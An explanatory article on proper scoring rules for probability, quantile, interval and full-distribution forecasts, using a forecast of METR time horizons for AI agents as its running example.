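# Scoring interval and imprecise forecasts of AI progress

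## What a scoring rule is and when it rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Meteorologists devised the first ones to judge probabilistic weather forecasts, and economists adopted them to elicit people's beliefs. Public forecasting websites use them too. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives two examples. Good Judgment Open uses a formula that Glenn Brier published in 1950, and Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability that a member gave to what happened.

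Forecasts of AI progress often come as ranges, because the systems improve quickly and the tests struggle to keep up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Wide ranges are a sensible response, but they are hard to score. A forecaster who knows little about where AI will be in a year should not be penalised for saying so, but should still score lower than one who knows more. The penalty for width must therefore be large enough to reward knowledge, but not so large that forecasters who know little pretend to be more certain than they are.

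### Two kinds of range

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how capable AI agents would be at software work by the end of the year. The forecast used METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the median guess for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40.

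"15 to 40 hours" is a range for a quantity. If METR manages to measure that quantity, the number of hours it publishes will fall either inside or outside the range.

Now suppose somebody asks a yes/no question instead, such as whether the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 will exceed 40 hours. A cautious forecaster might answer "10 to 40 per cent". This is also a range, but nobody can check whether it contains the right probability. The outcome will be yes or no, which corresponds to 100 or 0 per cent, and both lie outside the range. No observation could show that the right figure was 25 per cent.

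Cotra's range of hours already gives an exact answer to the yes/no question. If 40 hours is the 80th percentile, the chance of exceeding 40 hours is 20 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the hours but definite about every probability. The answer "10 to 40 per cent" leaves the probability open, and philosophers and statisticians call such a report an imprecise forecast. Good scoring formulas exist for ranges of hours, but a series of impossibility results stands in the way of any fixed formula that would make an honest range of probabilities the best thing to report.

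### Proper scoring rules

Whether a scoring rule rewards honesty depends on the forecaster's expected score, which is the average of the scores a report would earn under each possible outcome, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster actually believes. If the forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q* times the score for *p* when the event happens, plus (1 − *q*) times the score for *p* when it does not.

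A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than what the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Brier wanted a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy first stated the general idea clearly in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy, who used it in 1968.

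Many reasonable-looking rules do not reward honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die and the question "will I roll a 6?". The honest answer is one in six, or about 17 per cent. The obvious rule is to score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that somebody who said 80 per cent yes gets 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. Under that rule, reporting 17 per cent scores worse on average than reporting 0 per cent. The table gives the average score over the six faces of the die for four possible reports, under the obvious rule and two proper rules.

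| Report | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.167 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% (one in six) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

In the first column, the expected payment rises as the report falls further below the true probability, and it is highest when the forecaster reports a 0 per cent chance of a six. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a payment of *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). This is a straight line in *p*, so its highest point is at one end. Anybody who thinks an event less likely than not should therefore report 0 per cent, and anybody who thinks it more likely than not should report 100 per cent. Honest reporting lowers the expected payment for every forecaster except those who believe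 the probability is exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

The Brier score for a yes/no question is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty. A little algebra turns its expected value into

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows at the same rate in both directions. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by reporting a probability above or below their belief.

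The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), whose slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the expected score peaks. Metaculus uses the score as a reward, though it never rises above zero for yes/no questions. Waghmare and Ziegel reverse the sign and use it as a penalty. The Brier score also has two versions. Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that the common form runs from 0 to 1 and Brier's original from 0 to 2, because the original adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no". The honest 0.139 in the table would be 0.278 on Brier's original scale.

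A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. The standard example, given in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) and elsewhere, is the zero–one score, which depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent. Forecasts of 5, 17 and 30 per cent that a die will land on six all earn the same score. A forecaster who believes 17 per cent loses nothing by reporting it, but could also report 5 or 30 without penalty, so the score gives no reason to think hard about which of the three to report.

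Adjusting scores afterwards can easily make a proper rule improper. Multiplying every score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, keeps the rule proper, but dividing by a benchmark's score can make it improper. Weather services often report "skill scores", which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a six on one roll of the die is one in six, and the forecaster agrees with it. The reference's own Brier penalty is small if no six comes up and large if one does, so dividing by it makes an error on a "no" count 25 times as much as the same error on a "yes". The forecaster's best report is then 1 in 126, or under 1 per cent. Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of such hedging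 shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it is less of a problem for a weather service with thousands of forecasts than for anybody scoring a handful of questions about AI.

Proper rules also differ in how much they penalise errors. In a Metaculus comparison of 99 and 99.9 per cent forecasts under the log score, the bolder forecast gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses an extra 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score the extra loss is only about 0.018. Honest reporting gives the best expected score under both rules, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this remains true however much data is collected. Both rules also give only a weak incentive to avoid small departures from honesty. A forecaster who reports a probability five percentage points away from their actual belief loses 0.0025 in expected Brier score,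 which another reason to misreport could easily outweigh.

### What knowledge earns

The formula for the expected Brier score also shows that a forecaster who knows more can expect a better score. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent, 0.139 at one in six, and zero for somebody who is certain and right to be.

Suppose a second forecaster learns only whether the number rolled is even or odd. After an odd number, this forecaster gives the six a probability of 0 per cent and receives no penalty. After an even number, the honest report is one in three, with an expected penalty of 0.222. Over many rolls the penalty averages 0.111, against 0.139 for the forecaster who learned nothing. The log score also ranks the second forecaster higher, at −0.32 against −0.45.

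The result holds beyond the die example. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, for every proper rule, the expected penalty of an honest report is a concave function of the belief. This means the expected penalty for a blended belief (such as one in six, the average of one in three and zero) is at least the average of the expected penalties for the separate beliefs. So under a proper rule, extra information never hurts an honest forecaster on average, and under a strictly proper rule, it helps on average whenever it changes the forecast.

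The better-informed forecaster scores better only on average. A third of the time, the die lands on a two or a four. The better-informed forecaster has then given a six a 33 per cent chance, while the one who saw nothing has given it 17 per cent and gets the better score. It takes many questions for the scores to show reliably who knew more.

### Coverage and sharpness

A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability, and the median is the 50 per cent quantile. In Cotra's forecast the 20 per cent quantile is 15 hours, the median is 24 and the 80 per cent quantile is 40. A central interval leaves equal probability on each side, so "15 to 40 hours" is a central 60 per cent interval, with a 20 per cent chance of an outcome below it and the same chance of one above. The ends of a central interval need not be equally far from the median, and Cotra's are 9 hours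 below it and 16 above.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Honest and well-judged 60 per cent intervals should contain about 60 outcomes in a hundred and miss about 40, so we can learn little from a single interval. By March 2026 Cotra thought the January range was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported new METR results that put the best agents at tasks of about a working week, which is close to the top of the original range. If the final figure falls outside that range, the miss would be no evidence of dishonesty, because an honest 60 per cent interval should miss two times in five.

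Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas coverage also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should give the narrowest ranges they can while remaining calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often events occur. They support this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds, in each of which a computer draws a number representing the current weather, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centered on that number. An expert sees the number and forecasts that exact bell curve. A second forecaster ignores it and gives the long-run distribution of outcomes every time.

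The two forecasters look equally good by the usual test, which checks how often outcomes fall below each stated quantile. Each one's 60 per cent intervals contain 60 per cent of the outcomes. But the expert's intervals are 1.7 units wide and the other forecaster's are 2.4, so the expert's forecasts are much more useful, a difference that coverage alone cannot show. The simulation also includes another forecaster, based on an example from Hamill, who hands each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's ranges are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, yet the errors offset one another so well that coverage is never off by more than about a third of a percentage point.

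So neither coverage nor sharpness can serve as a rule for awarding points. Suppose a tournament awards one point whenever the outcome lands inside the range. Cotra's interval would earn 0.6 of a point on average, while "between zero and infinity" would earn the full point every time and give no information. Requiring 60 per cent coverage over the whole tournament does not solve the problem, because a forecaster with no knowledge can meet the requirement exactly by giving an infinite range on 60 questions out of a hundred and an absurd one, such as a time horizon of exactly one second, on the other 40.

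A rule that penalizes only width fails in the opposite direction, because the best report is then a single number, whatever the forecaster believes. Penalizing error as well doesn't fix this if the two penalties are wrongly balanced. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from the 1990s for choosing between statistical models, which adds the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome to the forecast's variance. Under this criterion, a forecaster whose honest uncertainty has variance *v* expects a penalty of 2*v* for reporting it and only *v* for claiming to be certain of the mean. A rule for ranges has to weigh width against misses at exactly the right rate. The interval score does this by adding the width of the range to a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it.

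## Scoring quantiles and intervals

A central interval such as Cotra's "15 to 40 hours" is a pair of quantiles, so a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting a quantile honestly can also score the whole interval. The usual formula for a single quantile is the pinball loss, which is the distance between the stated quantile and the outcome, multiplied by one weight if the outcome is above the quantile and another if it is below.

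### The pinball loss

Suppose a forecaster reports *r* as the quantile for probability τ (the Greek letter tau), and the outcome turns out to be *x*. The pinball loss is

- τ(*x* − *r*) if the outcome is above the report
- (1 − τ)(*r* − *x*) if the outcome is below it

For Cotra's 80 per cent quantile of 40 hours, τ is 0.8. An outcome of 50 hours, ten above the report, would give a loss of 8, and an outcome of 30 hours, ten below it, would give a loss of 2. Because each hour above the report adds four times as much loss as each hour below it, the forecaster minimises expected loss by reporting the value that the outcome is four times as likely to fall below as above, which is the 80 per cent quantile. For the median, both rates are one half, so the loss is half the distance between the report and the outcome.

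The general proof takes only a few lines. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome below *r*, and suppose the forecaster thinks about raising the report slightly. If the outcome is going to be below the report, the change adds to the loss at the rate 1 − τ. If the outcome is going to be above it, the change reduces the loss at the rate τ. On average, the loss therefore changes at the rate

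(1 − τ)*F*(*r*) − τ(1 − *F*(*r*)) = *F*(*r*) − τ.

Raising the report *r* lowers the expected loss while *F*(*r*) is less than τ and increases it once *F*(*r*) exceeds τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest where *F*(*r*) equals τ, which is the true quantile, whatever the shape of the belief. For example, a forecaster who thinks every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely has an 80 per cent quantile of 80. Reporting 80 gives an expected loss of 8, while reporting 70 or 90 gives 8.5.

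The Brier score cannot replace the new formula, because it would reward extreme answers. An organiser could ask for the number of hours that the outcome has an 80 per cent chance of staying below and, once the outcome is known, score the "80 per cent" as an ordinary probability forecast. The Brier penalty would be 0.04 if the outcome stayed below the number and 0.64 if it did not, so the forecaster would do best to give a huge number, such as a million hours. Kiefer's *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) makes the general point that when the probability is fixed and the value is left open, the forecaster's best choice is always at one extreme of the possible values.

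The pinball loss is one of a large family of scoring rules for quantiles. An organiser can apply any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both the report and the outcome, then take the pinball loss of the results. The honest quantile is still the best report because the function doesn't change which outcomes lie above or below the report.

### From two quantiles to the interval score

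Take a central interval from *l* to *u*, and let α be the probability that it leaves outside. An 80 per cent interval has α = 0.2, with 10 per cent on each side. The lower end is then the quantile for α/2 and the upper end is the quantile for 1 − α/2. Adding the two pinball losses gives a simple result:

- If the outcome is inside the range, each end is charged at the low rate α/2, and the two distances add up to the width. The total is (α/2)(*u* − *l*).
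- If the outcome is outside, the total is the same charge for width plus the full distance from the outcome to the nearer end.

Multiplying everything by 2/α turns this into the interval score:

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the formula back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Robert Winkler in 1972, and many statisticians call it the Winkler score. Organisers of several large forecasting competitions, on subjects from energy to retail sales, have used versions of it. The multiplier 2/α is 4 for a 50 per cent interval, 5 for 60 per cent, 10 for 80 per cent and 40 for 95 per cent. Moving the upper end out by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, and subtracts 2/α points if the outcome lies beyond the new end. The two effects balance when the chance of an outcome beyond that end is α/2, so forecasters get the best expected score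 by placing the end where they believe the chance is α/2.

Suppose a forecaster believes that every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, and an organiser asks for a central 80 per cent interval. The honest answer is 10 to 90. The table illustrates the balance by comparing this interval with three others centred on 50.

| Range | Width | Chance of a miss | Average penalty for misses | Expected score (lower is better) |
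|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 60% | 90 | 130 |
| 20 to 80 | 60 | 40% | 40 | 100 |
| 10 to 90 | 80 | 20% | 10 | 90 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

With the range 20 to 80, the outcome misses 40 per cent of the time and by 10 units on average, so the average miss distance over all outcomes is 4, and the multiplier of 10 makes the expected penalty 40. The honest range has the lowest expected score even though it misses one time in five. The expected score rises slowly at first as the range moves away from the honest one. A forecaster who narrows the range to 15 to 85 has an expected score of 92.5, which is less than 3 per cent worse, while overstating the coverage by ten percentage points.

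The score also depends on the range's position. "0 to 80" has the same width as "10 to 90" and the same 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, but its expected score is 100 because all the misses are on one side and some are large.

Gneiting and Raftery ran a larger test with 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose volatility changes from one step to the next. They compared three ways of making 95 per cent intervals. The first used the current volatility, the second always used the long-run spread of the series, and the third minimized average width while still covering 95 per cent of outcomes. All three covered about 95 per cent. The third method's intervals were the narrowest, averaging 3.79 units against 4.00 for the first, because they shrank to a single number when the outcome was hardest to predict. The third method would therefore rank first on coverage and average width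 alone. But on the interval score, where lower is better, it scored 10.64, against 9.55 for the first method and 16.09 for the second.

### Cotra's forecast

The time horizons of the best AI systems had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Cotra reached the January numbers by extending this trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra set the median somewhat higher, at 24 hours.

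Suppose a hypothetical rival had also given a central 60 per cent interval, of 20 to 30 hours. The multiplier for 60 per cent is 5, so the scores in hours are as follows.

| Final figure | Cotra, 15 to 40 | Rival, 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25 | 10 |
| 40 hours | 25 | 60 |
| 100 hours | 325 | 360 |

The rival scores better if the figure lands close to Cotra's median or between 17 and 33 hours. The last two rows roughly match the November results that Faisal reported and Cotra's revised guess from March.

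If Cotra's stated forecast in January was sincere, switching to the rival's range could not have improved Cotra's expected score, and the three quantiles are enough to prove it. Cotra gave a 20 per cent chance to outcomes above 40 hours, where the rival's score is always worse by 35 points, and a 20 per cent chance to outcomes below 15 hours, where it is always worse by 10. Together these make the rival's score worse by 7 + 2 = 9 points on average. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases the rival's score is better by at most 15 points, the difference between the two widths, which improves its average by at most 9. The rival's range can therefore at best tie, and only if Cotra thought that the whole of the middle 60 per cent lay between 20 and 30 hours, in which case 20 and 30 would have been correct quantiles too.

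At 100 hours, the penalty for the miss makes up 300 of Cotra's 325 points, and the difference between the two forecasters' scores is small compared with either score. Scoring the logarithm of the hours would reduce these large penalties.

All of this assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. If an organiser pays money according to the interval score, a forecaster who dislikes big losses has a reason to overstate the range. Widening it costs a little in every case and saves a lot in the cases where the forecaster is already losing most. Kiefer describes a way of paying for a quantile that avoids this, building on a 2009 method by Edi Karni. For an 80 per cent quantile it works like this:

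1. The forecaster reports a value.
2. The organiser draws a threshold at random from the possible values of the quantity.
3. If the threshold is above the report, the forecaster wins a fixed prize when the outcome falls below the threshold.
4. Otherwise the forecaster gets a lottery ticket with an 80 per cent chance of the same prize.

The forecaster wants to bet on the outcome whenever its chance of falling below the threshold is more than 80 per cent, and wants the lottery ticket otherwise. Reporting the true quantile produces that choice. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or gets nothing, the best strategy is to maximise the chance of winning, however cautious the forecaster is. The drawbacks are that payment depends more on luck and that the draw needs an upper limit, which is awkward for a quantity like the time horizon that has no natural maximum.

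### Central, modal and shortest intervals

"An 80 per cent range" could mean several things. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, ask which of these kinds of range are elicitable, meaning that under some scoring rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that range truthfully. The central interval is elicitable because it is a pair of quantiles.

The modal interval is also elicitable. The organiser fixes the interval's length, and the forecaster places it where it is most likely to contain the outcome, for example by naming the ten-hour window most likely to contain the final time horizon. The forecaster scores one point for a hit and nothing for a miss. This rule fails if forecasters can choose the length, but Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only rule that works when the length is fixed. The modal interval is little use for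 rewarding honest uncertainty, because a forecaster who is nearly sure of 24 hours and one who only slightly favours it will name the same window.

The shortest interval is the narrowest range that has at least the stated chance of containing the outcome. It often differs from the central interval. If a forecaster thinks values near zero are the most likely and larger ones steadily less so, the shortest 80 per cent interval starts at zero, while the central one leaves out the lowest 10 per cent of the probability. The two coincide when the forecaster's distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

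Brehmer and Gneiting show that no scoring rule elicits the shortest interval across a broad range of beliefs. Their argument uses an example from Frongillo and Kash, which is easy to follow in hours. Consider two beliefs about a time horizon:

- Belief A gives 80 per cent to the stretch from 0 to 10 hours, spread evenly, and 20 per cent to the stretch from 20 to 50 hours. The shortest 80 per cent interval is 0 to 10.
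- Belief B gives 80 per cent to the stretch from 0 to 20 hours, spread evenly, and 20 per cent to the stretch from 20 to 50 hours. The shortest 80 per cent interval is 0 to 20.

Now take a forecaster who holds belief A with a tiny admixture of belief B, say one part in a million. The stretch from 0 to 10 hours now has slightly less than 80 per cent, so the interval must extend to 20 to make up the difference. The correct answer has jumped from 0–10 to 0–20 because of a tiny change in belief. Expected scores are averages over outcomes, so the admixture moves them only about a millionth of the way to their values under belief B. Under belief A, 0–10 must have a clearly better expected score than 0–20. It still does after the admixture, so the scoring rule rewards the wrong answer.

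Quantiles can also jump when a forecaster thinks a range of values in the middle is impossible. But then every value in that range is a correct quantile and gets the same expected score, so a small change in belief only breaks the tie between them.

It is partly unresolved how widely the negative result applies. The proof for continuous quantities requires beliefs that give zero probability to a range of values next to the interval, as belief A does between 10 and 20 hours. Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open for beliefs that give every value some chance, such as blends of several bell curves. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) extend the result to scoring rules that may impose infinite penalties, and expect the answer to be negative for a wider class of beliefs. They also find an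 exception for the shortest range that the forecaster is 100 per cent sure contains the outcome. An organiser can elicit that range by penalising width and making the penalty for any miss infinite, though few organisers of real tournaments would want to do this.

### When the interval score is the only choice

For central intervals there is a choice of scoring rules, because the organiser can apply an increasing function to the numbers at each end before taking the pinball loss. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that three natural requirements narrow the choice:

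- Shifting the range and the outcome by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.
- Changing the units changes every score in proportion, so that scores in minutes are 60 times the scores in hours.
- Swapping high and low makes no difference, so that a miss above costs the same as an equal miss below.

Symmetry alone allows a large family of rules. Requiring either of the other two properties as well leaves only the interval score, apart from rescaling it or adding a term that the forecaster cannot influence. For the requirement about units, this result also assumes that the score changes smoothly with the ends of the range.

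Whether to accept the requirements depends on the quantity being forecast. For temperatures, it is reasonable to penalise a five-degree miss equally in winter and summer. For an AI time horizon, the first requirement means penalising a five-hour miss equally whether the true figure is 10 hours or 500, which an organiser may well not want. The uniqueness result is a good reason to choose the interval score over other proper scores only when its conditions suit the question.

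When a question has a whole-number answer, several central intervals can tie for the best expected interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with four possible outcomes, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which have probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent. The ranges 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 all qualify as central 80 per cent intervals and all have an expected score of 3, but their chances of containing the outcome run from 80 to 100 per cent. A forecaster asked how many laboratories will pass some milestone this year could face the same situation. Adding an instruction such as "give the shortest of them" does not help, because no score that is proper for the central interval rewards a forecaster for following it.

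### Any 80 per cent range, and "plus or minus"

An organiser might try to avoid these distinctions by asking for any range that has an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. If a forecaster believes all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, then 0 to 80, 10 to 90 and 20 to 100 are all correct answers. No scoring rule can give the best expected score to all the correct ranges and only to them.

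Suppose two beliefs both give the range 15 to 40 hours a chance of exactly 80 per cent. One gives the range 20 to 50 hours a chance of 90 per cent and the other gives it 70 per cent, so 20 to 50 is a wrong answer under both and must have a worse expected score than 15 to 40. A forecaster who weights the two beliefs equally gives both ranges a chance of exactly 80 per cent, so both are correct answers. But this forecaster's expected score for each range is the average of its expected scores under the two beliefs, so 20 to 50 must still score worse than 15 to 40.

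Fissler and colleagues place this in a general theory of questions with more than one correct answer, where an organiser can ask for any one correct answer or for the complete set. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases and rules with infinite penalties, scoring works for at most one of these requests, and sometimes for neither. For a quantile, an organiser can reward a forecaster for giving any correct value, but not for listing all of them or for naming the lowest. For 80 per cent ranges, an organiser can reward a forecaster for listing every range that has at least an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, but not for giving a single such range.

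The score for the complete list subtracts 0.8 of a point for each range on it and adds one point for each range that contains the outcome. A range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the outcome earns 0.1 on average, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.1, so the best list contains every range with a chance of at least 80 per cent and no others. Few people would fill in such a list by hand, since they would have to give, for every possible lower end, the nearest upper end that makes the range at least 80 per cent likely. Even the complete list does not always reveal the forecaster's whole belief, because different beliefs can produce identical lists.

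Fissler and colleagues also consider whether several everyday ways of asking for an interval can be scored properly. "Between zero and what?" can be, because the answer is a single quantile. "How many hours either side of 24 would make you 80 per cent sure?" can be too, because the answer is the 80 per cent quantile of the distance between the outcome and 24, so the pinball loss applies to that distance. "Give your best guess, plus or minus a margin" is different, because forecasters choose the middle as well as the margin. Fissler and colleagues prove that no scoring rule with smoothly varying expected scores works if the middle is meant to be the forecaster's own mean or median, and they conjecture that no scoring rule works at all. Asking for two quantiles avoids the problem.

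### Ranges with no stated probability

Asking forecasters only to "give a range" is worse, because it doesn't specify how sure they should be that the range contains the true value. Someone who thinks all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely could honestly answer 40 to 60, 10 to 90 or 2 to 98, ranges to which they would assign probabilities of 20, 80 and 96 per cent.

An organiser can still score the answers with a formula, but the best range to report then depends on the formula. With a multiplier of 5, the best report is the central 60 per cent interval, so the forecaster above should say 20 to 80 and expect a score of 80. Someone with the same belief who took "range" to mean near-certainty and answered 2 to 98 would expect a score of about 96, and someone who answered 40 to 60 would expect 100. All three report the same belief honestly, and their expected scores differ only because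 they guessed differently at what the organiser meant.

Some researchers have proposed scoring formulas that need no stated probability. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) discusses one by Schlag and van der Weele, in which forecasters report their "most likely interval". In its simplest version, a forecaster who misses gets nothing, and one who hits gets a reward equal to the share of the possible values that the range leaves out. Suppose the possible values run from 0 to 100. A forecaster who thinks all of them equally likely does best with a range 50 wide, which has a 50 per cent chance of a hit. A forecaster who is sure that the outcome lies between 40 and 60, and thinks all values in that range equally likely, does best by reporting exactly that range, which has a 100 per cent chance. A reader who sees only the ranges "25 to 75" and "40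 to 60" therefore can't tell that the first forecaster expected a hit half the time and the second was certain of one.

This also applies to ranges in essays and interviews about AI. "Somewhere between 15 and 40 hours" can be scored as a forecast only if its author gives a probability for each end or says that the range is, say, a central 60 per cent interval.

### Comparing intervals when nobody stated the quantiles

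Askanazi and colleagues ask what a researcher should do with two long series of interval forecasts when the researcher knows only that the claimed coverage of both is, say, 75 per cent, and not whether the forecasters aimed for central intervals, shortest intervals or something else. They conclude that the problem is difficult and "perhaps unsolvable".

They show what goes wrong when the researcher simply uses the interval score. In their example, the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and small values are the most likely. One forecaster correctly reports the shortest 75 per cent interval, which is 0.13 wide. Another aims for the central 75 per cent interval but puts both ends too high, so the reported interval is 0.19 wide and has only a 70 per cent chance of containing the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the expected interval score is 0.29 for the first forecaster and 0.26 for the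 second. The correct central interval would have scored best, at about 0.255. The first forecaster does worse than the second because the interval score rewards reporting the central interval, which the first forecaster was not trying to do.

The usual alternative is to discard any forecaster whose intervals have the wrong coverage, then prefer the one with the shortest intervals. Askanazi and colleagues object that this treats a slight shortfall in coverage as no better than a complete failure, while it penalizes excess coverage only through the extra width.

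As a compromise, a score could combine a penalty for width with a penalty for each percentage point of missing coverage, but the right balance between them depends on the shape of the forecaster's belief distribution. For a normal distribution, going from 95 to 94 per cent coverage shortens the interval by about 4 per cent. The penalty for the missing point must therefore exceed the width penalty saved, or forecasters will gain by reporting intervals that are too narrow. The saving differs for other shapes, and the researcher does not know the shape.

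Rules that award a point for each hit and subtract a fixed amount for each unit of width have a worse fault, which George Casella and colleagues described in 1993. Suppose a rule subtracts a hundredth of a point per hour of width, and a forecaster's belief is a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 20 hours, the honest 80 per cent interval is about 51 hours wide and scores 0.8 − 0.51 = 0.29 points on average. If the standard deviation is 40 hours, the honest interval is about 103 hours wide and scores 0.8 − 1.03 = −0.23. The forecaster would do better to give a single number, which never contains the exact outcome but has no width, so it scores zero. The rule therefore gives forecasters who know least the strongest reason to sound certain, and a tournament on AI progress most needs honesty from those forecasters.

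Askanazi and colleagues' objection to the interval score matters when comparing forecasts that others have already published. It matters much less for a platform that writes its own questions, because the platform can ask for the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles by name. Forecasters then know what the score rewards, and anyone who reports a different kind of interval has not answered the question asked. Central intervals also have a practical advantage, as Askanazi and colleagues acknowledge. If "15 to 40 hours" is a central interval for the time horizon, then the logarithms of 15 and 40 form a central interval for its logarithm. The same is not generally true of the shortest interval.

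The choice of which quantiles to ask for can change which method scores best. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) compares ranges built from International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts with ranges from simpler benchmark methods for 2013 to 2023. For inflation, the IMF-based ranges had better interval scores at the 50 per cent level, while the benchmarks tended to do better at the 80 per cent level, especially for forecasts further ahead. The IMF-based method was better at estimating the middle of the distribution, while the benchmarks were often better at estimating its outer parts, and a single interval cannot show this difference.

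Askanazi and colleagues argue that forecasters should replace intervals with full distributions, for which proper scores are readily available. Brehmer and Gneiting also see intervals as a step from single numbers towards full distributions, but they defend asking for several central intervals and averaging their interval scores, which is the idea behind the weighted interval score.

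## Scoring a whole distribution

An organiser who averages the interval scores of several central intervals is scoring a few quantiles of a forecaster's belief. Metaculus and many weather services instead ask for a curve that spreads probability over all possible values. Two scores for such curves are common. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, depends on how far from the outcome the forecaster placed the probability, while the log score depends only on how much they placed at the outcome. Both are strictly proper, so a forecaster who knows their own belief exactly should report it under either. Few people do, and the two scores penalise a curve that is too narrow or too wide by very different amounts.

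### Three ways to calculate the CRPS

A forecast of a quantity answers a yes/no question at every threshold. Cotra's three quantiles, for example, are answers of 20, 50 and 80 per cent to whether the time horizon will be below 15, 24 and 40 hours. If the final figure were 30 hours, the answers would be no, no and yes, and the three Brier penalties would be 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all possible thresholds:

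CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the term in bold is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Matheson and Winkler proposed the score in 1976. The sum runs along the scale of the quantity, so a CRPS for a time horizon is in hours.

The sum over thresholds also shows why the CRPS is proper. For a single yes/no question, the expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the belief and *p* the report. If *G*(*x*) is what the forecaster believes at each threshold, the expected CRPS is therefore

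∫ *G*(*x*)(1 − *G*(*x*)) d*x* + ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))² d*x*.

The report has no effect on the first part, and the second is zero only if the reported curve matches the belief.

The pinball loss, which scores one quantile, leads to the same number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles from 0 to 100 per cent. The forecaster who thinks every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely has an expected pinball loss of 8 for an honest 80 per cent quantile and 12.5 for an honest median. The average over all quantiles is 8.3, so the expected CRPS is 16.7.

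The third formula uses distances:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. Without the second term, the score would reward false certainty. The forecaster in the example would expect a distance of 33.3 after reporting the honest curve, but only 25 after putting all the probability on 50. The second term subtracts 16.7 for the honest curve and nothing for the single point, so the honest curve has the better expected score, 16.7 against 25.

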